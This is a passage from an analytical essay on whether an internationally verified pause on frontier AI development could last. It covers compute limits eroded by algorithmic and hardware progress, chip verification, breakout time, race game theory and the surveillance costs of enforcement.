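The draft's numbers date from November 2025. If methods have since improved sixfold, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would match one that needed 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> then. Scher and colleagues chose their limit to fall below models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The same limit might now allow a new model as capable as DeepSeek-R1. The technical body could tighten the limit immediately, but only for thirty days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree, and they would have to agree again every time methods improved.

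In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress. The draft's ban starts at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so it would still have stopped any model that came close to 10<sup>26</sup>. But if algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year, developers could match such a model without exceeding the draft's limit after about two and a half years.

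On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Plan A is more exposed than the MIRI draft, because it would publish new methods on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. Another user replied that the consequences depend on how much compute dangerous abilities require, and that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10<sup>26</sup>. Both points are fair, since the disclosure shows that the gap between permitted and frontier training is smaller than many people assumed, but nobody knows how far beyond today's frontier the danger begins.

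### Falling hardware prices

In 2023 Barnett argued that cheaper hardware would undermine a long pause. The price of computation had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban made hardware 11 times as expensive, three or four halvings would cancel the increase in about a decade. Based on an estimate of the brain's computation, Barnett thought that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which cost around $1 million at 2023 prices, might eventually be enough to train human-level AI.

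The arithmetic is right, but it depends on hardware continuing to improve at its old rate during the ban. A ban strict enough to raise prices 11-fold would probably also slow the research and investment behind better hardware. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so governments have more control over hardware than over ideas.

Since 2023, estimates of algorithmic progress have changed more than estimates of hardware progress. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for recent general-purpose models implies that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every four and a half months, twice as fast as in the computer-vision study that Barnett relied on. If that estimate is right and the old trend in hardware prices still holds, better methods now reduce the cost of a given capability about six times as fast as cheaper hardware does.

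Better chips would make the legal limit much harder to enforce during a long pause, though they would not raise it, because the draft measures clusters by their computing capacity. If prices kept halving every two and a half years, the equivalent of 16 H100s would cost about $500 after 25 years. Many people might then own that much computing power without thinking of it as AI hardware.

The draft's ban begins at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is also Barnett's figure for human-level AI. Scher and colleagues consider that level safe with the methods of 2025, while Barnett was considering what it might allow with much better methods. Both could be right, in which case the limit would protect people only while methods stayed close to today's.

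### How long the barrier would last

A simple formula shows how strict a long pause would have to be. It is a new calculation, and neither Barnett nor Scher and colleagues use it. Suppose that dangerous AI needs *G* times as much compute as a violator could obtain, and that better methods and cheaper hardware together shrink this gap at a rate *r* a year. The barrier then lasts

ln(*G*) / ln(1 + *r*) years.

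For example, the gap would be 10,000 if dangerous AI needed 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP with today's methods and violators could use 10<sup>24</sup>. The table also gives results for a smaller and a larger gap.

| Progress that leaks through each year | Gap of 100 | Gap of 10,000 | Gap of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues' estimate for methods) | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| Threefold (the draft's estimate for methods) | 4 years | 8 years | 13 years |
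| 32% (prices halve every 2.5 years, methods frozen) | 17 years | 33 years | 50 years |
| 10% | 48 years | 97 years | 145 years |
| 3% | 156 years | 312 years | 467 years |
| 1% | 463 years | 926 years | 1,388 years |

Without limits on research or hardware, a compute cap is useful only for a pause of a few years. If all research stopped but hardware kept to its old trend, the barrier would last 33 years with the middle gap. At 10% leakage, making the cap 100 times stricter adds only 48 years, while halving the leakage to 5% adds 92.

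A 10,000-fold gap is about 13 halvings. At the sixfold rate, better methods halve the compute needed about 2.6 times a year, so they would close the gap in five years. For the barrier to last a century, the compute needed could halve only once every seven and a half years. A ban would therefore have to prevent about 95% of today's algorithmic progress, even if hardware did not improve. To last a thousand years, it would have to prevent about 99.5%.

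Progress might be slower than this under a cap on compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where past efficiency gains had come from. An earlier study had estimated that methods for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from methods that help more as training runs get larger, above all the transformer. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the design it replaced at reaching an easy performance target, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one.

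Someone confined to small training runs would then gain at most about 52% a year, compared with 148% if the full 22,000-fold gain applied. A 10,000-fold gap would last at least 22 years instead of 10. However, the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than a developer could use with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so leakage close to the legal limit could be much faster than the small-scale figure suggests.

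A cap that limits researchers to small training runs could also lead them to test and discard good methods. Some methods have little benefit, or even do harm, in small runs and become valuable only in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A pause that limits both compute and research should therefore allow less progress than separate estimates for each limit would suggest.

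The formula's weakest assumption is that progress is steady. One more invention as useful as the transformer, at the 7.2-fold estimate, would shorten a 97-year barrier by 21 years, and the barrier at 1% leakage by almost 200. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of training common in 2017, and an invention of that size would remove nearly half of either barrier. An approach to AI that needed hardly any compute would bypass the barrier altogether. Progress could also slow as researchers ran out of easy improvements, which would make the barrier last longer.

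### What a century would require

With a 10,000-fold gap, a century-long pause could tolerate total leakage of about 9.6% a year from chips, published research and secret research combined. If computing prices halved only every ten years, a quarter of their historical pace, that alone would account for 7.2% a year. Methods could then improve by no more than about 2.3% a year.

Chips are the easiest part to check because chip factories are large and expensive, depend on specialised machines, and make products that inspectors can measure. The draft would let factories keep making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked every one. For a pause of a century, governments would probably also have to limit how powerful and how cheap those chips could become. They could test the chips' performance, but someone could keep a design for a better chip on a computer until they were ready to build it.

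Published research is also fairly easy to check, because anyone can read it, but forbidding its publication would be harder. Barnett notes that algorithmic progress comes mostly from small-scale experiments and ideas shared online, and concludes that stopping it would mean policing what people normally regard as free speech. Scher and colleagues hope for a narrow ban and point out that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. But the methods behind modern AI are already in papers and textbooks around the world, so new researchers could keep learning them throughout the pause.

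Secret research leaves the least physical evidence. A new training method may be a page of mathematics or a few hundred lines of code, which someone could test on a small number of chips. Inspectors would compare the code in monitored training runs with the list of approved methods, so they could find a new method if a developer used it there, but not if its inventor kept it for later. Scher and colleagues take some comfort from their estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. A government could conceivably keep track of that many people for a decade, though doing so would restrict their freedom. Over a century, it would also have to track several generations of their successors, and anyone who could get an existing AI system to do the work.

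Industry would lose most from the limits on chips. No clear line separates AI chips from other advanced ones, and the draft's limits cover any hardware that people could effectively repurpose for AI. A freeze strict enough for a century-long pause would probably hold back graphics, weather forecasting and scientific simulation too. If computing prices would otherwise have kept halving every two and a half years, a calculation after 25 years would cost about a thousand times as much as it would have without the freeze. The trend might not have lasted that long, but missing even a small part of that fall in prices would be a large loss.

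Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI and would impose costs on companies and financial markets. They expect the research ban to do negligible damage outside AI. That is more plausible for a ten-year ban, with chips still improving and exceptions for medicine, than for a hundred-year ban. Many sciences now use machine learning, and no laboratory could use a new method in a training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP until the technical body had approved it.

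Alignment research would face the same obstacle. Someone who invented a way of training models to be more honest would need permission to try it on anything but a small model, and officials would have to judge whether it also made models more capable. Refusing often would slow progress on safety and make a longer pause necessary, but approving too readily would let new methods shrink the gap that the pause depends on.

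## Detecting a violation and answering in time

Limits on chips and research are of little use unless each party can detect violations by the others early enough to respond. Inspectors have to confirm that declared data centres do only what their operators claim and that nobody is running a hidden one. Proving that something does not exist is much harder than showing what does, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, lists this among the challenges for any AI agreement. Both jobs get harder over time, because cheats can hide more and, if compute keeps growing, a hidden project can move faster.

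### Ways of checking

Most plans begin with chips, because big data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A country can use some of them alone, through its own intelligence services. Others require the country being monitored to let inspectors in, and others require an agreement about chip design.

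The simplest inspections need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Chips that could prove their own location would make some visits unnecessary, but Scher and colleagues warn that this technology is immature and that an owner could decline to update a chip's software. They want inspectors to have physical access from the start.

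Inspectors could follow new chips fairly easily from the few factories that make them to registered sites. The United States may already do something similar on a small scale. The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* relays a Reuters report that officials hid trackers in some shipments of AI servers to detect diversion to China. The government has not confirmed the report.

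Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand to see a suspicious site. They point out that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the total. Smuggling makes the search harder. Kokotajlo notes in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a deal depends less on whether Washington knows where China's smuggled chips are than on whether Beijing does. A government that has lost track of its own chips cannot disclose them, even if it wants to comply.

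The parties could also destroy hardware. Ord told Wiblin that the United States and the Soviet Union proved they were reducing their bomber fleets by cutting aircraft in half on the runway and pulling the halves apart, so that the other side's spy planes could see. He suggests that the United States and China could destroy equal amounts of computing capacity in a similar way. He adds that people took years to think of such methods for nuclear weapons, and that many who call AI verification impossible have thought about it for less than a day. That is a fair reason not to give up early. But watching a country destroy bombers or chips shows only how many it has destroyed, not how many it still has.

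Much of the equipment for closer monitoring does not exist yet. IFP, a US think tank, has recommended a consortium of government and industry to develop it, with hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre. The Oxford report also identifies a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who sees enough to rule out forbidden training may also see things that a rival could steal or target.

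### The verified pause in Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* sets out a timetable for these methods. In its scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, let AI advance under a shared ceiling, pause development when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project calls for a "verified slowdown".

The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that both sides could audit. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, that each site would have inspectors from both countries and perhaps from others, such as Singapore and Switzerland.

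Data centres used for research and training would have to publish what they do. Those serving customers could keep conversations private, but slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training. Kokotajlo prefers continuous publication to monthly audits, because a developer could use the weeks between visits to race ahead. The initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, by the project's estimate, and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

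The plan assumes that each side hides as many chips as it can. The project worked through a case in which China builds a secret data centre under a hydroelectric power station and fills it with smuggled chips. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is that a tenth of the compute makes research about a third as fast. By that rule, an effort with 1.5% of its rival's compute would work about a seventh as fast. The project estimates that the hidden chips would take somewhat more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

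Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's largest developers to get there in months. That is a good reason to want an agreement, but it does not make the agreement safer. Plan A's pause ends eleven years after signing, which leaves little margin even if the estimate is right. A thirty-year pause would give the hidden project nearly three times as long as it needs.

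### How far behind the followers are

The time available to respond also depends on how close the competitors are. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put the American lead over China at about six months. Scher and colleagues had estimated in November 2025 that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought that if the two countries paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

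Models that anyone can download lag by a similar amount. In September 2026 they were roughly six to eight months behind the leading closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such comparisons leave out the stronger systems that leading companies have not released.

If the United States stopped when China was six months behind, China could take longer than six months to catch up. Kokotajlo thinks much Chinese progress comes from American work, through published ideas, espionage and *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If the leader stopped, its followers would have less and less to copy.

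### Gan's model of the response window

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this observation into a model of how long a pause between two rivals could last. A follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. Suppose that the gap is *G* when the leader stops, that the follower's own research closes an amount *a* each month and that diffusion closes a share *δ* of what is left. The follower then catches up after

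(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

In the main example, which also allows research to speed up over time, the follower starts six months behind and catches up in 12 months. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements and calculated that diffusion would have to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress.

Suppose both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes. The leader has to discover this and restart before the follower catches up. Its *response window* is the catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart. Gan sets the restart time to zero in the main example.

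The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but the window shrinks. Gan assumes that both countries keep building data centres, so that compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A project that starts cheating two years into the pause can do research four times as fast as one that starts on the first day. Inspections that took ten months to find a secret project would be fast enough at the start, but too slow a year later, when the follower would catch up in 8.6 months.

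Governments can compensate for a shorter window with more monitoring, up to the point where it costs too much. Gan gives each government a value of 2.5 for continued cooperation, 3.2 for a breakout that the rival does not answer in time, and 1.0 for an open race, which is what follows if the rival does answer. If inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that they do so within a window of *w* months is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. Cheating does not pay as long as

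*m* ≥ (1/*w*) × ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383/*w*.

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, but monitoring with a monthly discovery rate of *m* reduces that gain by 27*m*. Neither country will therefore accept a discovery rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months long.

| Months since the pause began | Response window | Discovery rate needed per month | Will both countries pay for it? |
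|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months after 18.9 months. Effective monitoring is still possible after that, but it costs more than cooperation is worth to the two governments. Changing Gan's assumptions moves the date:

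| Change to the example | Cooperation is supportable until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and can verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

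Shared safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending cooperation. The 31.8-month figure instead comes from the pause's scheduled end. Gan's example is a 36-month pause, and after 31.8 months so little time is left that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up.

These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates. Gan chose the values of cooperation and cheating, and the cost of monitoring, without evidence. The shrinking window is a more reliable result than any of the dates, because it depends only on a fixed gap and a secret project that can work faster each year.

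A shorter lag would leave less time to respond. If a follower had been keeping pace three months behind the leader, and depended on diffusion about as much as in Gan's example, the formula above would give a catch-up time of around six months. That is less than 6.89 months, so the agreement could not begin unless monitoring cost less than Gan assumes.

Gan's standard for deterrence is also low. At the start of the pause, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time to make cheating not worth the risk. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To catch 90% of breakouts within the 12-month window, inspectors would need a discovery rate of about 0.19 a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. People who think one successful breakout could kill everyone would be unlikely to accept a system that fails to catch most breakouts in time.

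Deterrence also fails if the threat to restart is not believable. When Gan uses the scenario's own catastrophe risks, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in disaster. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, and the follower would know this. Six months of safety research make the threat believable, but cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

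The example makes a breakout look less dangerous than it would be under a moratorium, because the leader's pause ends after 36 months. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and overtakes the paused leader, the leader then restarts with far more research capacity and still reaches the final capability level first. Being overtaken for a while is a disaster only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something decisive. A moratorium has no scheduled restart, so a leader that failed to notice the breakout would not get this chance to catch up.

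### Why a long pause cannot let compute grow

Gan's example covers only three years, so the longer projections here are new calculations using the same equations and Gan's figures for the follower. If compute doubled every six months, the response window would be about one month after five years and about one day after ten. Compute is unlikely to double twenty times in a decade, but even if it doubled only every two years, the window would shrink to about five months after ten years and about one month after twenty.

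However long the pause lasts, total compute could grow only about 14-fold before the window shrank to 6.89 months. That is 5.4% a year over fifty years, or 2.7% a year over a century. Better research methods would also speed up a secret project, so compute would have to grow even less. A pause of decades would therefore have to freeze compute almost completely or reduce it, whereas a pause of a year or two could let it grow.

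Plan A lets compute grow and tries to make the growth reversible. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, a hundredfold increase in compute makes AI research about ten times as fast. If developers stopped a year away from superintelligence and the deal broke down after such an increase, they might then be about a month away. Plan A would therefore allow each country to destroy the data centres the other had built since the agreement, an arrangement the AI Futures Project calls *mutually assured compute destruction*. New chips could need a regular code from the rival country to keep working. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China in one such as Canada, where the other side could seize them with less risk of a world war.

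This would make an open collapse of the agreement less dangerous, because both sides would return to roughly the compute they had at the start. It would do much less against a secret project, whose chips would have no such switch and whose location the rival would not know. Someone would also have to maintain the switches and protect them from hackers for as long as the pause lasted.

Dismantling the hardware would give other states more time to respond to a violation. Scher and colleagues think that if governments decommissioned existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough capacity to attempt superintelligence. They decided against this because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. Ord suggests restricting the handful of companies that produce crucial chipmaking equipment, which would limit growth while leaving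 existing chips in use.

It is uncertain how long that bottleneck will last. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines that make the most advanced chips. OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* relays a Reuters report that Chinese scientists, including former ASML engineers, completed a prototype of such a machine in early 2025. The prototype was still being tested. But once a second country can make the machines, dismantling the industry requires that country's consent, and even then its engineers would know how to rebuild it.

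Reducing compute also makes hidden chips more important. Suppose two countries each declare a million chips and one of them hides another 15,000, or 1.5% of its declared stock. If both then destroy 90% of what they declared, the hidden chips equal 15% of what each has left. The secret project is no faster than before, but the open projects that might have stayed ahead of it are much slower. Deep cuts would therefore be safest after inspectors had found nearly all the hidden chips, and a pause that relied on such cuts would need better detection than Plan A does.

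### Breakout time and the Iran nuclear deal

*Breakout time* is how long a party would need to get from what an agreement allows to what it is meant to prevent. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's stock of enriched uranium and the centrifuges that produce it, with the aim of keeping Iran at least a year away from having a bomb. Other governments would then have time to notice a violation and respond. The deal later broke down because of political disputes, not because the breakout time was miscalculated.

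Applied to AI, this means setting the ceiling well below the level that is itself dangerous. A harmless model might still be so close to a dangerous one that a secret project could close the gap before anyone noticed. The ceiling should be low enough that a skilled and well-funded team starting from it would need, say, three years to build a dangerous model. A generous target is worth having because nobody can predict AI progress precisely. If the true breakout time is a third of the estimate, a three-year target still leaves one year, but a one-year target leaves four months.

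The distance matters more for AI than for uranium, because better AI speeds up the research that produces its successor, while a kilogram of enriched uranium doesn't help enrich the next. In Gan's scenario, developers at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second only three. Pausing at the halfway point rather than at the start would therefore cut the breakout time by five-sixths, and any growth in compute during the pause would cut it further.

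Plan A pauses near the top of this range because the AI Futures Project wants very capable systems to work on alignment during the pause. This makes the breakout time short, so the plan has to rely on continuous monitoring and data centres that can be destroyed. Scher and colleagues would stop before AI can automate AI research, which leaves more room for mistakes but gives researchers weaker tools. Stopping there is safer for a pause of many decades, since it does not require every inspection to work quickly throughout.

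Governments could lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips, so a stronger model with fewer chips might be as safe as a weaker one with more. They could also order companies to delete their most capable models, but a cheat could still start from the best model that people had already downloaded, since nobody can take those copies back. If downloadable models are six to eight months behind the frontier, deleting the frontier models might gain about that much time.

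Governments might also have to lower the ceiling over time. If someone published a much more efficient training method, the breakout time from every permitted model would shrink, and governments would have to withdraw chips or stronger models to restore it. Iran's deal restricted a material that few people used, whereas governments in the fiftieth year of an AI pause might have to take away systems that hospitals, companies and millions of households had relied on for decades.

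## Why states would join, stay or cheat, and what enforcement would cost

Monitoring makes cheating harder, but whether a government wants to cheat depends on what it hopes to gain from superintelligence and how much it fears losing control of it. Critics of a moratorium say no country will hold back and let a rival take the lead. Supporters answer that superintelligence would kill the winner of the race too, so no country gains by building it first.

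### The race as a game

Suppose two countries are equally close to superintelligence, and each can either race or pause. Critics usually see this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to find out when that is true.

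In the model, winning the race safely is worth 1 to a country, and losing it safely is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. If either country builds a superintelligence that escapes control, both get −*C*. When *C* is 1, a catastrophe is as much worse than losing as winning is better. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built, but racing also makes it faster. Against a rival that pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%. The formula then gives these payoffs:

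| What the countries do | Payoffs if *C* = 1 | Payoffs if *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 each | 0.50 each |
| One races and the other pauses | 0.57 for the racer, 0.06 for the other | 0.33 for the racer, −0.19 for the other |
| Both race | 0.28 each | −0.03 each |

When *C* is 1, the critics are right. If its rival pauses, a country gets 0.57 from racing and 0.50 from pausing. If its rival races, it gets 0.28 from racing and 0.06 from pausing. Both countries therefore race, and each gets 0.28 instead of the 0.50 it would have got if both had paused.

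When *C* is 3, a country that breaks a joint pause lowers its own payoff from 0.50 to 0.33, so neither country wants to break it. But each would rather race than pause alone. Roussel and colleagues call this a trust game, because both countries prefer the joint pause and each will race only if it expects the other to.

### How the result depends on beliefs

With these figures, a joint pause is stable once *C* reaches about 1.6, meaning neither country gains by breaking it. Above about 8.9, a country should pause even if its rival is racing. Between those values, the right choice depends on how likely the rival is to pause. If *C* is 2, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 79% likely to do so. That threshold falls to 48% if *C* is 3 and 20% if *C* is 5, so governments that fear a catastrophe more need less trust in their rival.

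Other beliefs matter too. This table applies the formula to two evenly matched countries:

| What both governments believe | Joint pause is stable from *C* = | Pausing alone is best from *C* = |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser still gets 30% of what winning is worth | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The race is twice as unpredictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe | 2.9 | 5.2 |
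| Racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe | 0.6 | 21 |

In the last row, greater danger makes a joint pause easier to keep but a lone pause harder to justify. This is because in the model a country gains speed by taking risks, so a more reckless rival is also more likely to win.

The second row suggests that countries could make a pause more stable by agreeing to share the benefits of superintelligence. If the loser could count on about 60% of what the winner got, a joint pause would be stable even for governments that thought a catastrophe no worse than total defeat. But a country with superintelligence might be powerful enough to break its promise to share.

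Real competitors are rarely evenly matched. If one country's lead gave it a 73% chance of winning, it would keep to a joint pause if *C* were at least 0.4, but the country behind would do so only if *C* were at least 2.8, because it has more to gain by racing while the leader stands still. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore depend especially on how much China, which is behind, fears losing control of AI.

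*C* stands for what governments believe, and they may be wrong about it or judge it by their own interests. Rulers who expected to lose power, and perhaps their lives, if a rival won might see a global catastrophe as little worse than defeat. *C* would then be close to zero for them, and they would race.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so a government's view of the danger can change with an election.

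### What changes over a century

The model suits a short pause better than a long one. It treats the race as a single decision, and it values a joint pause at 0.50 because the pause ends with one of the countries building a safe superintelligence. A prize a hundred years away would give a government much less reason to stay in the agreement. If governments gave that prize no weight, and thought a century of pausing no better than losing the race to a rival whose superintelligence was safe, a joint pause would be stable only if *C* were at least 5.7. That is too pessimistic, since most governments would much rather live under a pause than under a victorious rival, but the threshold for a very long pause is probably still well above 1.6.

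Each new leader would also have to decide whether to stay in the pause. Suppose both countries change leaders every eight years on average, and each new leader has a 95% chance of being worried enough to continue. The chance that every leader continues is then about 88% over ten years but 28% over a hundred. Roussel and colleagues also expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more than two competitors, and a century gives other countries time to catch up.

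### Barnett's comparison with tax havens

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett cites tax havens as a reason to expect someone to defect. Governments share a strong interest in taxing capital, but a country that sets a very low rate attracts money from all the others, and tax havens have survived repeated international attempts to get rid of them. Barnett thinks the reward for breaking an AI pause would be far greater, because AI can substitute for human labour. The defector might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

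He concludes that a long enough pause would probably require a world government, and that creating one might mean war with countries that refused to join. His warning about a global police state after the first few decades also assumes that AI becomes cheaper to build. He admits that this is uncertain and depends on how well humanity can coordinate.

The comparison with tax havens is weak for the next ten years. A haven costs other countries some revenue, which they can tolerate, but governments that believed a defector might kill everyone would try much harder to stop it. Defecting would also be harder than becoming a tax haven, which any small country can do by passing a law, because frontier AI needs thousands of chips that only a few factories can make.

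The comparison becomes more convincing as the cost of building dangerous AI falls. Suppose a forbidden project would cost $10 billion today, and strict controls let the cost fall by a factor of only 1.1 each year. It would cost about $85 million after fifty years and $730,000 after a hundred. At first only large states and companies could afford to cheat, but eventually many thousands of people could.

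### What members could do about a defector

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that they expect the United States and China to be able to bring nearly every other country into. Their draft offers members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries outside it would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a non-member worked towards superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could then use other means to disrupt the project.

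In Roussel and colleagues' model, a penalty does not have to be enormous to deter a country from racing. When *C* is 1, a country gains only 0.07 by racing against a rival that pauses, so a penalty that was sure to be imposed and worth more than 7% of the value of victory would deter it. Deterring a government that thought a catastrophe no worse than defeat would take a penalty of about 20%. However, a penalty works only if it hurts the defector before it wins. Sanctions can take years to do serious damage, and a country that had already become richer than everyone else could ignore them.

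These measures are much more credible against a small country than against the United States or China. Neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. Their main threat against each other would be to resume development, which would restart the race. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between letting a suspected secret project continue and abandoning the agreement so that they can build superintelligence themselves.

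By joining, the United States would also give up its lead, and both countries would risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Paying for inspections looks like a smaller obstacle, though governments have barely begun to fund them. The US government's centre for AI standards and testing receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The initial monitoring equipment for Plan A alone could cost up to a thousand times what the US centre receives in a year.

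### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Barnett's fear of a police state draws on an idea Nick Bostrom published in 2019. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been beneficial, harmful or mixed. None has been a black ball, his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is a nuclear bomb that people could make at home from common materials. Real nuclear bombs need materials that are very hard to produce, but that was luck, since physicists could not have known it before doing the research.

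The *vulnerable world hypothesis* holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the world's current one, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few would use a destructive technology even if it harmed them.

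A "black ball" is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Governments would need policing that could stop almost every attempt to use one in advance if individuals could use it, and strong global governance if only states could. Superintelligence that was cheap to build could require both.

Barnett quotes Bostrom's example of such policing, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to computers for analysis. When the software detects something suspicious, an official watches the recording and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom meant this to illustrate what prevention might require, and did not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true.

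The need for such measures depends on how many people could do the damage. Suppose a million people could each build a dangerous AI system, and one of them tried each year. For a 90% chance that none succeeded in a century, police would have to stop 99.9% of attempts, which would be very hard without watching nearly all of the million. If only fifty organisations had enough chips, inspectors could watch those fifty and leave everyone else alone.

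### Would a pause lead to a police state?

One critic of Barnett's essay thought global totalitarianism extremely unlikely, with or without a pause. The critic argued that Western countries would not accept Bostrom's kind of surveillance or submit to other states that wanted to impose it, and that people and governments would almost certainly end a pause that could continue only under totalitarian rule. Barnett replied that totalitarian states were among the most influential of the last century, and that about a quarter of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies.

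The critic has the better argument about a ten-year pause. Dangerous AI would probably still need large data centres for most of that time, so governments could enforce the rules without monitoring ordinary people. If enforcement became oppressive, citizens who remembered life before the pause could demand an end to it.

The critic's reply defends the people who call for a pause, but it doesn't show that a pause could last a hundred years. If Barnett is right about what enforcement would eventually require and the critic is right that states would refuse, the pause would end. The reply also assumes that people would face a clear choice between a pause and totalitarianism. More likely, governments would tighten surveillance gradually as AI became cheaper, and each generation would compare the latest measure with the ones it grew up with. Autocracies could adopt such measures without public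 consent.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their agreement, such as centralised data centres and the tracking of researchers. To limit abuse, they propose defining the authorities' powers narrowly, requiring transparency and giving several countries a share of control. They think the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism. They estimate that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence with little public oversight, between one and ten people might control it and could gain unrivalled economic and military power.

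This is a good reason to prefer a ten-year pause to a race, at least for someone who expects superintelligence within those ten years. It is a slightly awkward argument for Scher and colleagues to make. Nobody can use a superintelligence to rule the world unless it obeys them, and Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will solve alignment in time. People who are more optimistic about alignment should find the argument more persuasive than they do.

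The comparison changes with time because a race carries most of its risk at once, while a pause adds some every year. If a race had a 20% chance of ending in permanent dictatorship and enforcing a pause had a 0.2% chance each year, the pause would carry about a 2% risk over ten years and 18% over a hundred. The cumulative risks would be equal after about 112 years. Whoever built superintelligence after the pause might also gain too much power. These rates are invented, but they show that the enforcement system would have to be very safe to justify Scher and colleagues' claim over a century.

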